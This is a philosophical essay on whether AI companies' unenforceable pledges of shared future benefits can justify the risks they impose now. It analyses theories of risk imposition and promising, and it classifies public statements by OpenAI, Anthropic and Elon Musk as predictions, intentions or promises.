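# Can unenforceable promises of future AI benefits justify imposing risk now?

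## What does it mean to justify a risk by a promised benefit?

To impose a risk is to expose other people to a chance of harm through one's own activity. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians, chemical plants on their neighbours, and airlines on the people under their flight paths. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) impose risks on a far larger group, possibly everyone alive, and some of them say that everyone will share in what AI earns or discovers. Few people outside the companies can hold them to this. Can such a statement help justify the risk now, or can only a benefit that people can claim by right do that?

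The exposed are the people who bear the risk, whether or not they use AI or profit from it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are averages of expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable but assigned the main responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the people who decide how much risk to run are mostly not those most vulnerable to it.

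AI companies also have not asked the people they expose to risk for their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asks the passengers first, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people before releasing a new model. Häggström admits that individual consent is hard to apply on this scale, since giving everyone a veto would block every large project, while giving no one a veto would leave some people bearing a risk they never agreed to. Elections fought on the subject might provide collective consent instead, but in Häggström's judgment no such consent had been given. Without consent, a company needs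 some other justification, and the benefits of AI are the obvious candidate.

### Why the exposed are owed a justification

Risk analysts usually define "risk" as an expected value, the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The definition is convenient because an analyst can add up all the risks and all the benefits of an activity, then approve it if the benefits are greater.

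Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this sum leaves out how the benefits and risks are distributed. Suppose a polluting factory in Sweden brings the country economic gains that outweigh the total health risk. The neighbours bear all of that risk and receive a much smaller share of the gains, yet the factory is acceptable by this calculation. Hansson asks for reasons why a particular person, Ms. Smith, should have to bear the risk, whereas the standard approach requires only reasons for accepting the risk as such.

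In Hansson's view, everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) that others should not put their health or property at risk. The right cannot be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying on the road, and a right that forbade this would forbid nearly all of social life. It is also hard to justify a probability below which the right lapses. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people who think stealing a pin violates someone's rights have set no minimum for harms that are certain, so they have no principled place to set one for harms that are only possible. Hansson therefore asks under what conditions the right is overridden, and calls this the exemption problem.

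One answer would permit a risk whenever a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who benefits, which is how the Swedish factory got its approval. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person herself would be too strict. It would stop all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. Hansson then allows exchanges of risks and benefits. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being free to drive. The risks and benefits exchanged can also differ in kind. One person may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, and buy the product of another factory that has neighbours of its own. A risk would then be acceptable if it belonged to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But a society could meet that condition while a protected class took nearly all the gains and workers in dangerous jobs ended up only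 marginally better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final proposal, which he calls preliminary, adds that the system must be equitable, so that those who bear the risks get a fair share of the benefits.

### The argument from a pledge

With that background, the case for relying on a company's word has four steps, the last of them its conclusion:

1. Whoever imposes a risk on people owes them a justification for it.
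2. A large enough benefit to those people can supply the justification.
3. The developer has pledged such a benefit.
4. Therefore the pledge helps to justify the risk now.

A pledge here is any public statement, whether or not it is a promise, that presents a future benefit as something the speaker will provide. OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, with any excess going to a charity, is the best-known example from the AI industry.

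The second premise is open to dispute. Hansson would ask whether the benefit was a fair share as well as a large one. A more basic objection is that compensation may not be able to justify a risk at all. Nozick had suggested that someone may impose a risk if they commit beforehand to compensate fully for any resulting harm, leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, replies that compensation rights a wrong only when it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. Nobody can offer that in advance for something they fully intend to do. They can offer a good deal, which may tempt people into accepting a risk they would otherwise have refused. But then the people's agreement justifies the risk, and somebody has to ask them for that agreement.

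We can still assume the second premise is true for the sake of argument. If it is false, pledges fail to justify AI risks for a reason unrelated to enforcement. If it is true, there is still a gap between the third step and the fourth, because the second premise is about a benefit and the third is about a statement that there will be one. We therefore need to test whether pledging a benefit can justify a risk.

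Some philosophers who let payments count in favour of a risk also require some security that the payments will be made. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses two of them. Yunmeng Cai requires that a risk come with a guarantee of compensation for its victims. Rahul Kumar would permit commercial aviation on terms that include due care and give anyone it injures a claim to compensation. Both a guarantee and a claim give victims more security than an airline's announcement that it intends to pay. However, Cai and Kumar are writing about payment for harm, and a promised share of the profits might need less backing or more.

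### The town and the firm

Suppose a firm's activity gives each resident of a town a 1% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000 per resident. The firm pledges to pay each resident $3,000 if the venture succeeds. Accepting the second premise means accepting that $3,000 in hand would justify the risk.

The residents may never receive the $3,000. The venture may fail, in which case the firm owes them nothing under its own terms, or it may succeed and the firm may still not pay. Enforcement makes payment more likely if the venture succeeds but does little to prevent failure, so even a perfectly enforceable pledge would be worth less than $3,000 when the firm starts work.

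A share of the gains is also different from compensation. A resident who loses $100,000 and later receives $3,000 is still down $97,000. The law addresses such losses separately, through liability. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for any resulting injuries even if they took reasonable care, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil extends this reasoning to the development of frontier AI. Whether a firm is liable for the harm it does is independent of whether it shares its profits.

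How much the $97,000 matters morally depends on when one judges the risk. Endörfer describes a dispute about this among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so millions of small conveniences cannot add up to outweigh one death. Some contractualists judge the risk beforehand and give each person's complaint less weight the less likely the harm is. Others take the position of whoever can be expected to suffer the harm and give that person's complaint full weight.

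Endörfer gives the example of falling aircraft debris that exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. The airline might pay $500,000 to each person the debris hits, or it might pay 50 cents to everybody under the flight path and nothing more to those who are injured. The expected value per person is the same, so before any debris falls, a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents was all they were owed. The firm's $3,000 has the same weakness, since it goes equally to people who are harmed and people who aren't.

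The example also favors the firm because the residents can lose only money, and more money can make up for that loss. Some of the harms that people fear from AI cannot be repaired this way. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores the idea that it is wrong to risk a harm that nobody could repair even in principle, and also wrong to risk a reparable harm so large that nobody could realistically repair it. Mass death is a harm of the first kind, and a financial loss too large for the firm that caused it to repay might be one of the second. If a pledge cannot justify the risk in the town, where only money is at stake and the pledged $3,000 exceeds the expected loss of $1,000, it can hardly justify risking a harm that no sum of money could repair.

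### From prediction to property

The firm can say very different things about the same $3,000. *A Simple Theory of Promising* (Owens 2006) explains what a speaker commits to with each kind of statement. Its example is someone whose friend wants company at an anti-war march and needs to know whether to keep them a seat on the coach.

The speaker may only be predicting that they will probably come, so it makes sense for the friend to keep them a seat. Someone who makes such a prediction must not mislead the friend, must have reasonable grounds, and must warn the friend if the prediction starts to look wrong. They have no duty to march, so if the next day's newspaper changes their mind about the war, a timely warning is enough. A firm that says it expects to be paying residents $3,000 each in ten years is in the same position.

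Someone who states an intention has decided what to do, which sounds firmer than a forecast, but they can still sensibly add that they are not promising to do it. Owens holds that someone who merely reports an intention has the same duties as the forecaster, namely to be sincere and to warn of a change of mind. If the firm announces a plan to pay, then drops it and promptly tells the residents, it has not broken a duty to pay them, because it never had one.

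Someone who promises to do something has a duty to do it, and a warning no longer discharges that duty. The promisee, the person who receives the promise, gains a right to performance and can normally release the speaker from the duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), described this as a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other person's will in the matter. Philosophers disagree about where that authority comes from and whether a group as large as humanity can hold it.

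A promise can bind a firm morally but leave the residents with no recourse if the firm breaks it. Thomas Hobbes thought "the bonds of words" too weak to restrain ambition and avarice without the fear of some coercive power. An enforceable contract provides that power, because a resident can sue and a court can order the firm to pay.

At the far end of the range, the residents already own the money, or shares in the venture, because the firm has transferred them. In the earlier cases the firm could leave the residents with nothing by failing to act, but here it would have to take something away from them. Shares may still turn out to be worthless if the venture fails, but the residents no longer depend on the firm to hand them over.

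### The five-part test

What a company calls its pledge is a poor guide to where the pledge falls on this range. A document with "commitment" in its title may contain only intentions, and a contract may include a clause that leaves it with no effect. A pledge is enforceable if its content is definite, an identified party can bring a claim, a court or other body can hear the claim and order an effective remedy, and the company cannot change the terms alone. The firm in the town could make a pledge that fails any of these conditions.

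| What the pledge needs | A pledge that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Definite content | "Residents will share generously in our success": no sum and no date. |
| An identified claimant | "We will spend $3,000 per resident on worthy causes": no person or body can say that the money is theirs. |
| A forum | "We will pay each resident $3,000; this pledge binds us in honour only": no court will hear the case. |
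| An effective remedy | A subsidiary with no assets signs a contract to pay each resident $3,000: a resident can win in court and collect nothing. |
| Terms the pledger cannot change alone | "We will pay each resident $3,000 under a policy that our board may amend": the board can lower the figure to zero. |

A benefit that passes all five parts is a secured entitlement. Predictions and bare intentions cannot pass because they create no duty to pay that a forum could enforce. A promise passes only if something beyond the speaker's word secures it. Instead of contracting with each resident, the firm might place shares in a trust whose terms it cannot change, with a trustee who can sue on the residents' behalf. For AI, where billions of people may be exposed to the risk, such a representative is probably the only practical claimant.

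## Which statements by AI companies and their leaders are promises?

Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he'll give every kid in America shares*, reported two statements about shared wealth by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI. In a September 2026 interview, Musk predicted "effectively universal high income". In October he wrote that in the following year he would give one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America. If universal high income never comes, Musk's prediction will have been wrong, but he won't have broken a promise, as he would by not giving the shares.

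### Predicting, intending and promising

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" makes a promise by saying it. "I'll pay you on Friday" can also be a promise in the right setting. Austin thought that an insincere promise abuses the practice of promising but is still a promise, so a company that never intended to share anything could still have promised to.

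John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) gives a stricter list of conditions. A promise must concern the speaker's own future act, so a man can promise to make sure that his brother pays, but he cannot make his brother's promise for him. The hearer must want the act done, and the speaker must believe this. It must also not be obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises his wife not to leave her in the next week, which is more likely to worry than comfort her. If the promise is sincere, the speaker also intends to do the act. A promise differs from a statement of intention because the speaker means the words to create an obligation and means the hearer to recognise this.

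On Owens's account, that obligation is why an honest and timely warning excuses someone who abandons a forecast or a plan, but not someone who breaks a promise.

Searle's condition about acts that would happen anyway matters for statements about AI's benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described many of these benefits as seemingly inevitable because powerful market forces drive them. If he is right, Anthropic is forecasting what the industry will produce with or without it, rather than offering to supply those benefits itself.

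### Telling them apart

Company documents rarely contain the words "I promise", so a reader has to judge from other features of a sentence whether it makes a promise at all. That question comes before the five-part test of whether anyone could enforce the promise.

To tell whether a statement is a promise, it helps most to check who is supposed to act. In April 2026 Musk recommended a universal high income "via checks issued by the Federal government", so the US Treasury would pay, and Burleigh notes that Musk has not pledged to fund it himself. A statement can also use the word "promises" without making one. Amodei writes of "promises of dignity and equality that we owe to every human being", but in context "we" includes governments and rich countries as well as AI companies, and he is describing an old moral obligation that AI might help to meet.

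A promised act must also be within the speaker's power. Musk could give one SpaceX share to each of America's roughly 72 million children, which by Burleigh's calculation would use 1.5% of his approximately 4.8 billion shares. He could not fund a universal high income himself, since his entire fortune of $904 billion would give each person in the United States a single payment of about $2,636. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes a similar limit for OpenAI when he writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". OpenAI could not sensibly promise universal prosperity, only a definite contribution to it.

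A statement can be a promise without giving a date or amount. "I'll make it up to you" is a promise, though it is hard to show that someone has broken it. Similarly, OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to "use any influence we obtain" over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but does not specify what anyone would receive, or when. OpenAI made a more exact commitment in the same document. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, but an outsider could at least ask whether the trigger had occurred.

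The wording of the benefit clause has also changed. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted to help ensure that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". By 2018 it had replaced "want" with the firmer "commit", but it had also dropped "evenly". That loosened the standard, because a very unequal distribution could still count as being for the benefit of all.

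A promise also differs from an announced intention in that only a promisor needs someone else's release to cancel. Altman expects OpenAI to update its positions, and writes that the company will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This is a promise, but only to give notice of changes, which anyone who announces an intention already owes.

A conditional statement can still be a promise if the condition depends on events. OpenAI owes nothing under its Charter if it never gains any influence over AGI, but the commitment applies if it does. A statement like "I'll pay you if I still want to" doesn't bind the speaker, because the condition is the speaker's own choice. One part of Anthropic's October 2026 plan for a public benefit fund comes close to this, since later additions of shares would be at the board's discretion, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk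 vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026).

### Ten statements

The last two documents in the sample are both from OpenAI. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out the company's three main goals in June. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced policy ideas in April, including a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth through what Tech Policy Press called "vague mechanisms".

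| Speaker and date | Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | It will use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. | Promise, very vague | OpenAI is the one acting and writes "commit", but there is no amount, date or named recipient. |
| Amodei, October 2024 | AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. | Prediction | Amodei calls it a prediction, and it depends on many other people. |
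| Amodei, January 2026 | Anthropic's co-founders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". | Report of a promise | The donors and the share are clear. The date and the recipients are not. |
| Musk, April 2026 | Federal checks are the best answer to unemployment from AI. | Recommendation | The government would pay. |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | A Public Wealth Fund should give every citizen a stake. | Proposal | OpenAI offers the idea as a starting point for discussion. |
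| Altman, April 2026 | "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." | Aspiration | There is no act that OpenAI could fail to perform. |
| Altman, April 2026 | OpenAI will be open about changes to its principles. | Promise | The act is OpenAI's own, and any change triggers it. |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI." | Intention | It is one of three current goals, with no date or price, and OpenAI can revise it. |
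| Musk, September 2026 | There will be "effectively universal high income". | Prediction | Musk calls it a prediction, and he could not pay for it. |
| Musk, October 2026 | He will give every child in America one SpaceX share in 2027. | Promise | The giver, the amount and the year are clear, and he owns the shares. |

Musk's statement about SpaceX shares is the hardest to classify. "I will" can introduce either an intention or a promise, and journalists read it both ways. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, called it a pledge, while Leong (2026), in *Musk Pledges One SpaceX Share To Every US Kid In 2027*, also described Musk as "declaring his intention". Musk didn't say how or when he would hand over the shares, or what the age limit would be. But most people make promises by saying "I will give you this", without a hedge, to people who would like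 to have it, and Musk could expect his readers to take his statement that way. His follow-up, that this would be "the first of many", is a much weaker promise because it has no number or date. Even the clearer promise of one share would give American children about $150 each and give nothing to everyone else exposed to the risks of AI.

In the January 2026 entry, from *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the past tense. Austin noticed that saying "I promise" makes a promise, while saying "I promised" reports one. Amodei's sentence is therefore good evidence that the co-founders made a promise, but it doesn't include the terms. He adds that staff have pledged shares worth billions and that Anthropic has committed to matching those donations. He still thinks the economic problem will ultimately require government intervention.

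In its policy announcement, OpenAI also said it would itself provide research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Those figures are much more definite than anything in its proposal for the public's stake in AI. Elsewhere, Altman has gone further and proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to Prospect. The Fulcrum reports that he wanted other AI companies to match the offer. An offer can become binding once the other side accepts it, but proposing a scheme to the government does not by itself promise anything to the public.

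The argument from a pledge therefore often fails at its third step, before the question of enforcement comes up. Musk's universal high income and OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund are not pledges, because somebody else would have to provide most of the benefit. The four entries that contain or report a promise cover good use of influence, notice of changes, donations to unspecified recipients, and a share worth about $150. None of them is a promise to give people everywhere a stated part of the income from AI.

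### When the forecaster controls the outcome

Some predictions come from people who can make them come true. A landlord who tells a tenant "I don't expect the rent to go up" is forecasting his own decision. The tenant may turn down another flat because of it, and the landlord may have said it for that reason. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expected the company's success to lead to more philanthropic support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity. She is one of the co-founders who have pledged most of their wealth, so, like the landlord, she was partly forecasting her own decisions.

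Searle would say that the landlord has promised nothing unless he meant to take on an obligation, but even without a promise he is not free to do as he likes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that anyone who intentionally or negligently leads others to expect a certain action must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss those people would suffer if it didn't happen. The landlord can often do this by warning the tenant early enough to look for another flat.

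A warning may do much less for people exposed to the risks of AI, because it helps only while somebody can still act on it, and they cannot undo a risk they have already run. Few members of the public had any choice about the exposure, so the people whose reliance matters are mostly legislators and regulators who held back from regulating because they expected the gains to be shared. If a company encouraged them to hold back, then dropped its plans to share the gains after the danger had passed or the harm had occurred, a warning would not be enough. I think the company would owe something closer to compensation, or the benefit itself, even though it had never promised either.

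A speaker has this duty only if they invited people to rely on what they said. Dario Amodei warned that everything in his 2024 essay could easily be wrong, and Altman wrote that widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed". Those warnings weaken any complaint that the two men misled people. They also make the statements less useful as a justification for risk, since a company cannot warn that a benefit may not arrive and then rely on it as though it were guaranteed.

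### What audiences hear

Sorting these statements can look pedantic, because audiences hear promises anyway. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* described OpenAI's principles as a promise of "universal prosperity", although Altman had written "We want". Pollard and Grantham-Philips wrote that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the public a share of the profits. If people now expect a share, and the companies gain goodwill from this, the choice of verb may seem unimportant.

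William Paley argued in 1785 that a promisor must keep a promise in the sense in which he knew the other side understood it. In his example, the conqueror Temures promises a garrison that he will shed no blood if they surrender, and when they do he buries them alive. This reasoning counts against a company that hedges its words while hoping that the public will miss the hedge. It does not bind a company to every headline about it, but a company that notices a flattering mistake in the press and benefits from it has some duty to correct it.

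Audiences also interpret these statements differently. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's fund reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for public funds as endorsements of his own plan, but he wants legislation rather than relying on the companies to keep their word. Whether a statement is a promise also affects which criticism will succeed. OpenAI can truthfully deny breaking a promise of universal prosperity because it never made one, but it would find it harder to answer the charge that it let people expect more than it had committed to provide.

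### The same words in securities law

US securities law puts predictions and intentions in one class. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, "forward-looking statements" include both revenue projections and management's plans and objectives for future operations. If a listed company identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, investors generally cannot win damages for being misled by it. This is why company announcements often end with a notice that sentences containing "expect", "intend", "plan" or "will" may not come true. The Act also creates no duty to update such a statement, so it sets a lower standard than Owens does for someone who drops an announced plan.

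The protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that Anthropic was preparing an offering for as early as November and OpenAI was planning one for 2027. The protection also does not cancel contracts, so a company that has signed an agreement to pay a charity cannot escape the debt by calling it forward-looking. But people who own no shares gain little from these limits. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, only those who bought or sold the securities can sue for damages, and they can recover their investment losses but not the benefit that the public never received.

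## Is a pledge to humanity owed to anyone?

Suppose an AI company posts a notice on its website saying "We promise humanity a tenth of our profits from AI", and intends the promise to be binding. It later makes those profits and keeps them all. Has it wronged anyone?

Breaking an ordinary promise wrongs a particular person. If Joe has promised to return Jane's book, he owes that duty to Jane, which makes it a directed duty. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, gives three marks of such a duty: Jane may demand the book, she may blame Joe if he doesn't return it, and only she can forgive him. Other duties are owed to no one in particular. Someone who lets a famous painting rot in a damp cellar may be acting badly without wronging any particular person, since no art lover has a better right to complain than any other, and none of them can forgive the owner.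 Breaking the company's pledge would be wrong whichever kind of duty it has, but people can say that the company owes them the money only if its duty is like Joe's.

Philosophers have several explanations of why Joe's promise binds him to Jane. All of them work well enough for two people talking about a book, but they give different answers when the promise is addressed to eight billion people and their descendants.

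### Leading people to expect the money

T. M. Scanlon traces the duty to the assurance that a promise gives. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, has six conditions:

1. The speaker freely and deliberately leads the hearer to expect that the speaker will do something, unless the hearer agrees to let it go.
2. The speaker knows that the hearer wants to be assured of this.
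3. The speaker is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think the attempt has worked.
4. The hearer knows that the speaker has these aims and beliefs.
5. The speaker wants the hearer to know this, and knows that the hearer does.
6. The hearer knows that the speaker wants and knows this.

When all six conditions hold, the speaker must do the act unless the hearer consents to its not being done or the speaker has some special justification. Scanlon's other principles about raising expectations allow a warning or compensation instead, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains, but Principle F requires the act itself. It applies even when the hearer has not acted on the promise. In Scanlon's example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. If you promise, you are obliged not to tell it, even though he would have behaved the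 same way if you had refused.

Suppose a woman follows AI news, would like a share of the profits, and reads and believes the company's notice. The company doesn't know her name, but it has good reason to think it has readers like her. If that general knowledge satisfies the third and fifth conditions, the company owes her the payment. Under Principle F, it owes nothing to a herder who has never heard of the company, a child who will be born in 2060, or a reader who thought the notice was a publicity stunt, because none of them expects anything from it.

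That last result is awkward. Scanlon himself discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his next one. Either that promise doesn't bind him, or something other than the hearer's expectation makes it binding. If it doesn't bind him, then a company with a terrible record would likewise owe the public less than one with a good record. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and offers a modified version meant to avoid this.

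Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise a different objection, which is especially hard to answer when nobody can enforce the pledge. The reader needs a reason to expect the money. If a court could enforce the notice, she would have one. Without a court, the obvious reason is that the company has promised and is therefore obliged to pay. But on Scanlon's account the company is obliged only once she expects payment, so her expectation and its obligation each depend on the other.

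Kolodny and Wallace escape the circle by appealing to the social practice of promising. In their view, the practice explains why people must keep promises, while the hearer's expectation explains why breaking one wrongs the hearer. John Rawls had relied on the practice alone, arguing that someone who takes advantage of a fair practice and then ignores its rules is free-riding on everyone who keeps them. A company that gained goodwill by using the word "promise" and then kept the money would fit that description, whether or not the herder had heard of the promise. Scanlon objected that this picks the wrong victim, since Joe wrongs Jane and not the whole community of people who make promises. That objection is a good one in Joe's case, but the company may have committed a wrong that has no particular victim.

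### Hearing, accepting and joining in

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines a case very close to the company's notice. She places an advertisement in the *Boston Globe* inviting all residents of the area to rely on her going to bed before midnight every night in October. Thomson doubts that this gives Bostonians her word. Some will never see the advertisement, and others will wonder why they should care when she goes to bed.

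Uptake is missing. For Thomson, uptake means that the other person both receives the invitation to rely and accepts it. A person can accept without caring about what is promised. If Thomson phones you to swear that she will eat her spinach tonight and you politely say "Okay, fine", she is bound even if you don't care at all. She is not bound if you tell her you don't believe her, however much you care. People have more reason to care about a tenth of an AI company's profits than about a stranger's bedtime, but most of them would still never see the notice.

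Even so, the notice might give something to people who have not yet replied to it. Thomson describes a promisor as giving the promisee a power to acquire a claim, rather than the claim itself. The company's notice would then be a standing offer that anyone could turn into a claim by accepting.

Margaret Gilbert thinks the promisee must do more. In her account, a promise is a joint commitment, a view that Salice and Massin (2025) set out and criticise in *So Close and Yet So Far*. Joe and Jane together commit themselves to a plan in which Joe returns the book, and each must openly express readiness to make that commitment. Neither can then cancel it alone. Gilbert thinks that populations as large as a country's can be jointly committed, but their members must still have expressed their readiness in some way. The herder has expressed no such readiness to the company, and neither has anyone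 unborn.

Salice and Massin prefer the view of Adolf Reinach, a German philosopher who wrote about promising in 1913. Reinach thought that a promise must reach the person it is made to, but that this person need not accept it unless the promise is conditional on acceptance. Suppose Laura tells her flatmate Sam, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm," and Sam says nothing. At 5 pm he still has the authority to tell her to go, which he would lack if she had only mentioned her plans. On this view, the company is bound to everyone who has read the notice, including those who were indifferent to it, but not to those it never reached.

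The main argument for requiring acceptance is that people may not want what others promise them. Charles Fried, a legal philosopher, held that a promisee must at least be able to refuse. Salice and Massin answer that the promisee's power to release the promisor already protects people from unwanted promises. With AI, a person might refuse the tenth because accepting it would look like agreeing to the risk. Someone who has never heard of the notice can neither refuse the promise nor release the company from it, so the company cannot treat that person's silence as agreement to anything.

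### Who gets the right to decide?

Joseph Raz and David Owens explain promises as exercises of a normative power, meaning an ability to change one's duties by an act intended to change them. For Raz, people have this power because it is valuable, since it lets them commit themselves to others and so cooperate and build trust. In his example, someone promises a hospital patient to visit tomorrow, and the promise binds even though the patient shows no reaction. This leaves room for a duty to people who have not accepted the promise. To extend that duty to people who have not even heard the promise, one would have to show that a power to bind oneself to all of humanity is worth having. It might be, since some companies may want to bind themselves before the money arrives.

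Some philosophers doubt that anyone has such a power. David Hume compared promising to transubstantiation, because the speaker's will alone is supposed to create the obligation. Murphy (2025) argues against natural normative powers in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All the Rest*.

Owens gives the power a more specific purpose. People often want the right to decide what someone else must do, and they value that right for its own sake, beyond any interest in knowing what will happen. If you promise me a lift home, I get to decide whether you have to drive me. People exposed to AI risk plausibly want a similar say over what AI companies do, and the notice gives them little of it.

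The notice could be eight billion separate promises or a single promise to humanity as a body. If the promises are separate and the company made $80 billion, a tenth would come to $8 billion, or one dollar each, and any person could waive their dollar without affecting anyone else's. If there is a single promise, nobody has the right to decide whether to demand or waive the money, because humanity has no procedure for doing either. OpenAI's commitment to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all can only be a single promise, since good conduct cannot be divided into shares for each person to waive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by James Stacey Taylor that accounts like Owens's cannot make sense of promises to dead or absent people, who cannot exercise authority over anyone. On that argument, such accounts cannot make sense of a single promise to humanity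 either.

### Can somebody stand in for humanity?

The requirements of uptake and release seem less strict in light of promises that people already take seriously. Suppose a daughter promises her dying mother that she will pay for her younger brother's schooling. The mother thanks her and dies that night. The mother can no longer be disappointed or release her daughter, but most people would say that the daughter is still bound. So a promise can survive when nobody is left to cancel it. However, the mother heard and accepted the promise, and most of humanity has not done the same with the pledge of future AI benefits.

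H. L. A. Hart considered a man who promises a friend that he will look after the friend's elderly mother. Hart held that the man owes this to the friend, while the mother only stands to benefit. The public would be in a similar position to the mother if an AI company promised a donor, a government or its own staff that it would pay a tenth of its profits to the world. Whoever accepted the promise could complain if the company broke it, but could also release the company from it without asking the people who were going to receive the money.

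Future people raise a further difficulty because they cannot accept a pledge now. Hallie Liberto argues that uptake has a "backward reach", meaning it can come after the duty has begun. A university that offers a scholarship to next year's best student is already bound, though nobody yet knows who that student will be. Once the results come out, the winner can accept or decline the money. A company might similarly be bound to people born in 2060, provided its pledge lasts until then and somebody tells them about it. The analogy fits a fund with a stated sum for each person much better than it fits a general aim of helping posterity.

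A representative could accept a promise on behalf of people who can't accept it themselves. Parents do this for small children, and the philosopher Albrecht has argued that a parent can even accept their own promise to a child, because they are already responsible for the child. An AI company has no such responsibility for humanity, so this argument doesn't allow it to accept its own promise on humanity's behalf. A government has a better claim to speak for its citizens, including those not yet born, whom its treaties already affect. For example, if the US government accepted Altman's proposal to put 5% of OpenAI into a sovereign wealth fund, there would be a real promisee. But that government would represent about 4% of the world's population, and it could later release OpenAI from the promise on terms that those people disliked.

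A politician's manifesto is the comparison most favourable to the company. It is addressed to millions of voters, and few people think a party may break its promises to the majority who never read them. But voters can respond as a group. They can elect the party with its manifesto in mind, and at the next election they can punish it or in effect forgive it. The people addressed by the company's notice have no vote on whether the company gains or keeps its position.

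Some legal systems, including Scotland's, enforce promises that nobody has accepted. In a 2007 case quoted in Mitchells Roberton's *Promises, Promises and Artificial Intelligence*, Scotland's most senior judge said that "acceptance by the promisee is not necessary to the constitution of a promise". According to the law firm MSHB Legal, the leading case, from 2013, requires clear and unambiguous words from someone who wishes to be bound. The promisor then cannot withdraw, even if nobody has relied on the promise. SCL's *Contract Formation in Scotland* adds that the promise must be distinct from an offer, which would need accepting. The *Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995* usually requires a promise to give something for nothing to be in writing, but not if the promisor makes it in the course of business.

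*Unilateral Promises* compares the Scottish rule with two similar sets of model European rules, and reports that most other European systems either enforce only limited kinds of unilateral promise or require acceptance. Scottish practice is good evidence for Reinach's view that acceptance is optional, but it does not settle who could sue when the company has promised a tenth to all eight billion people together.

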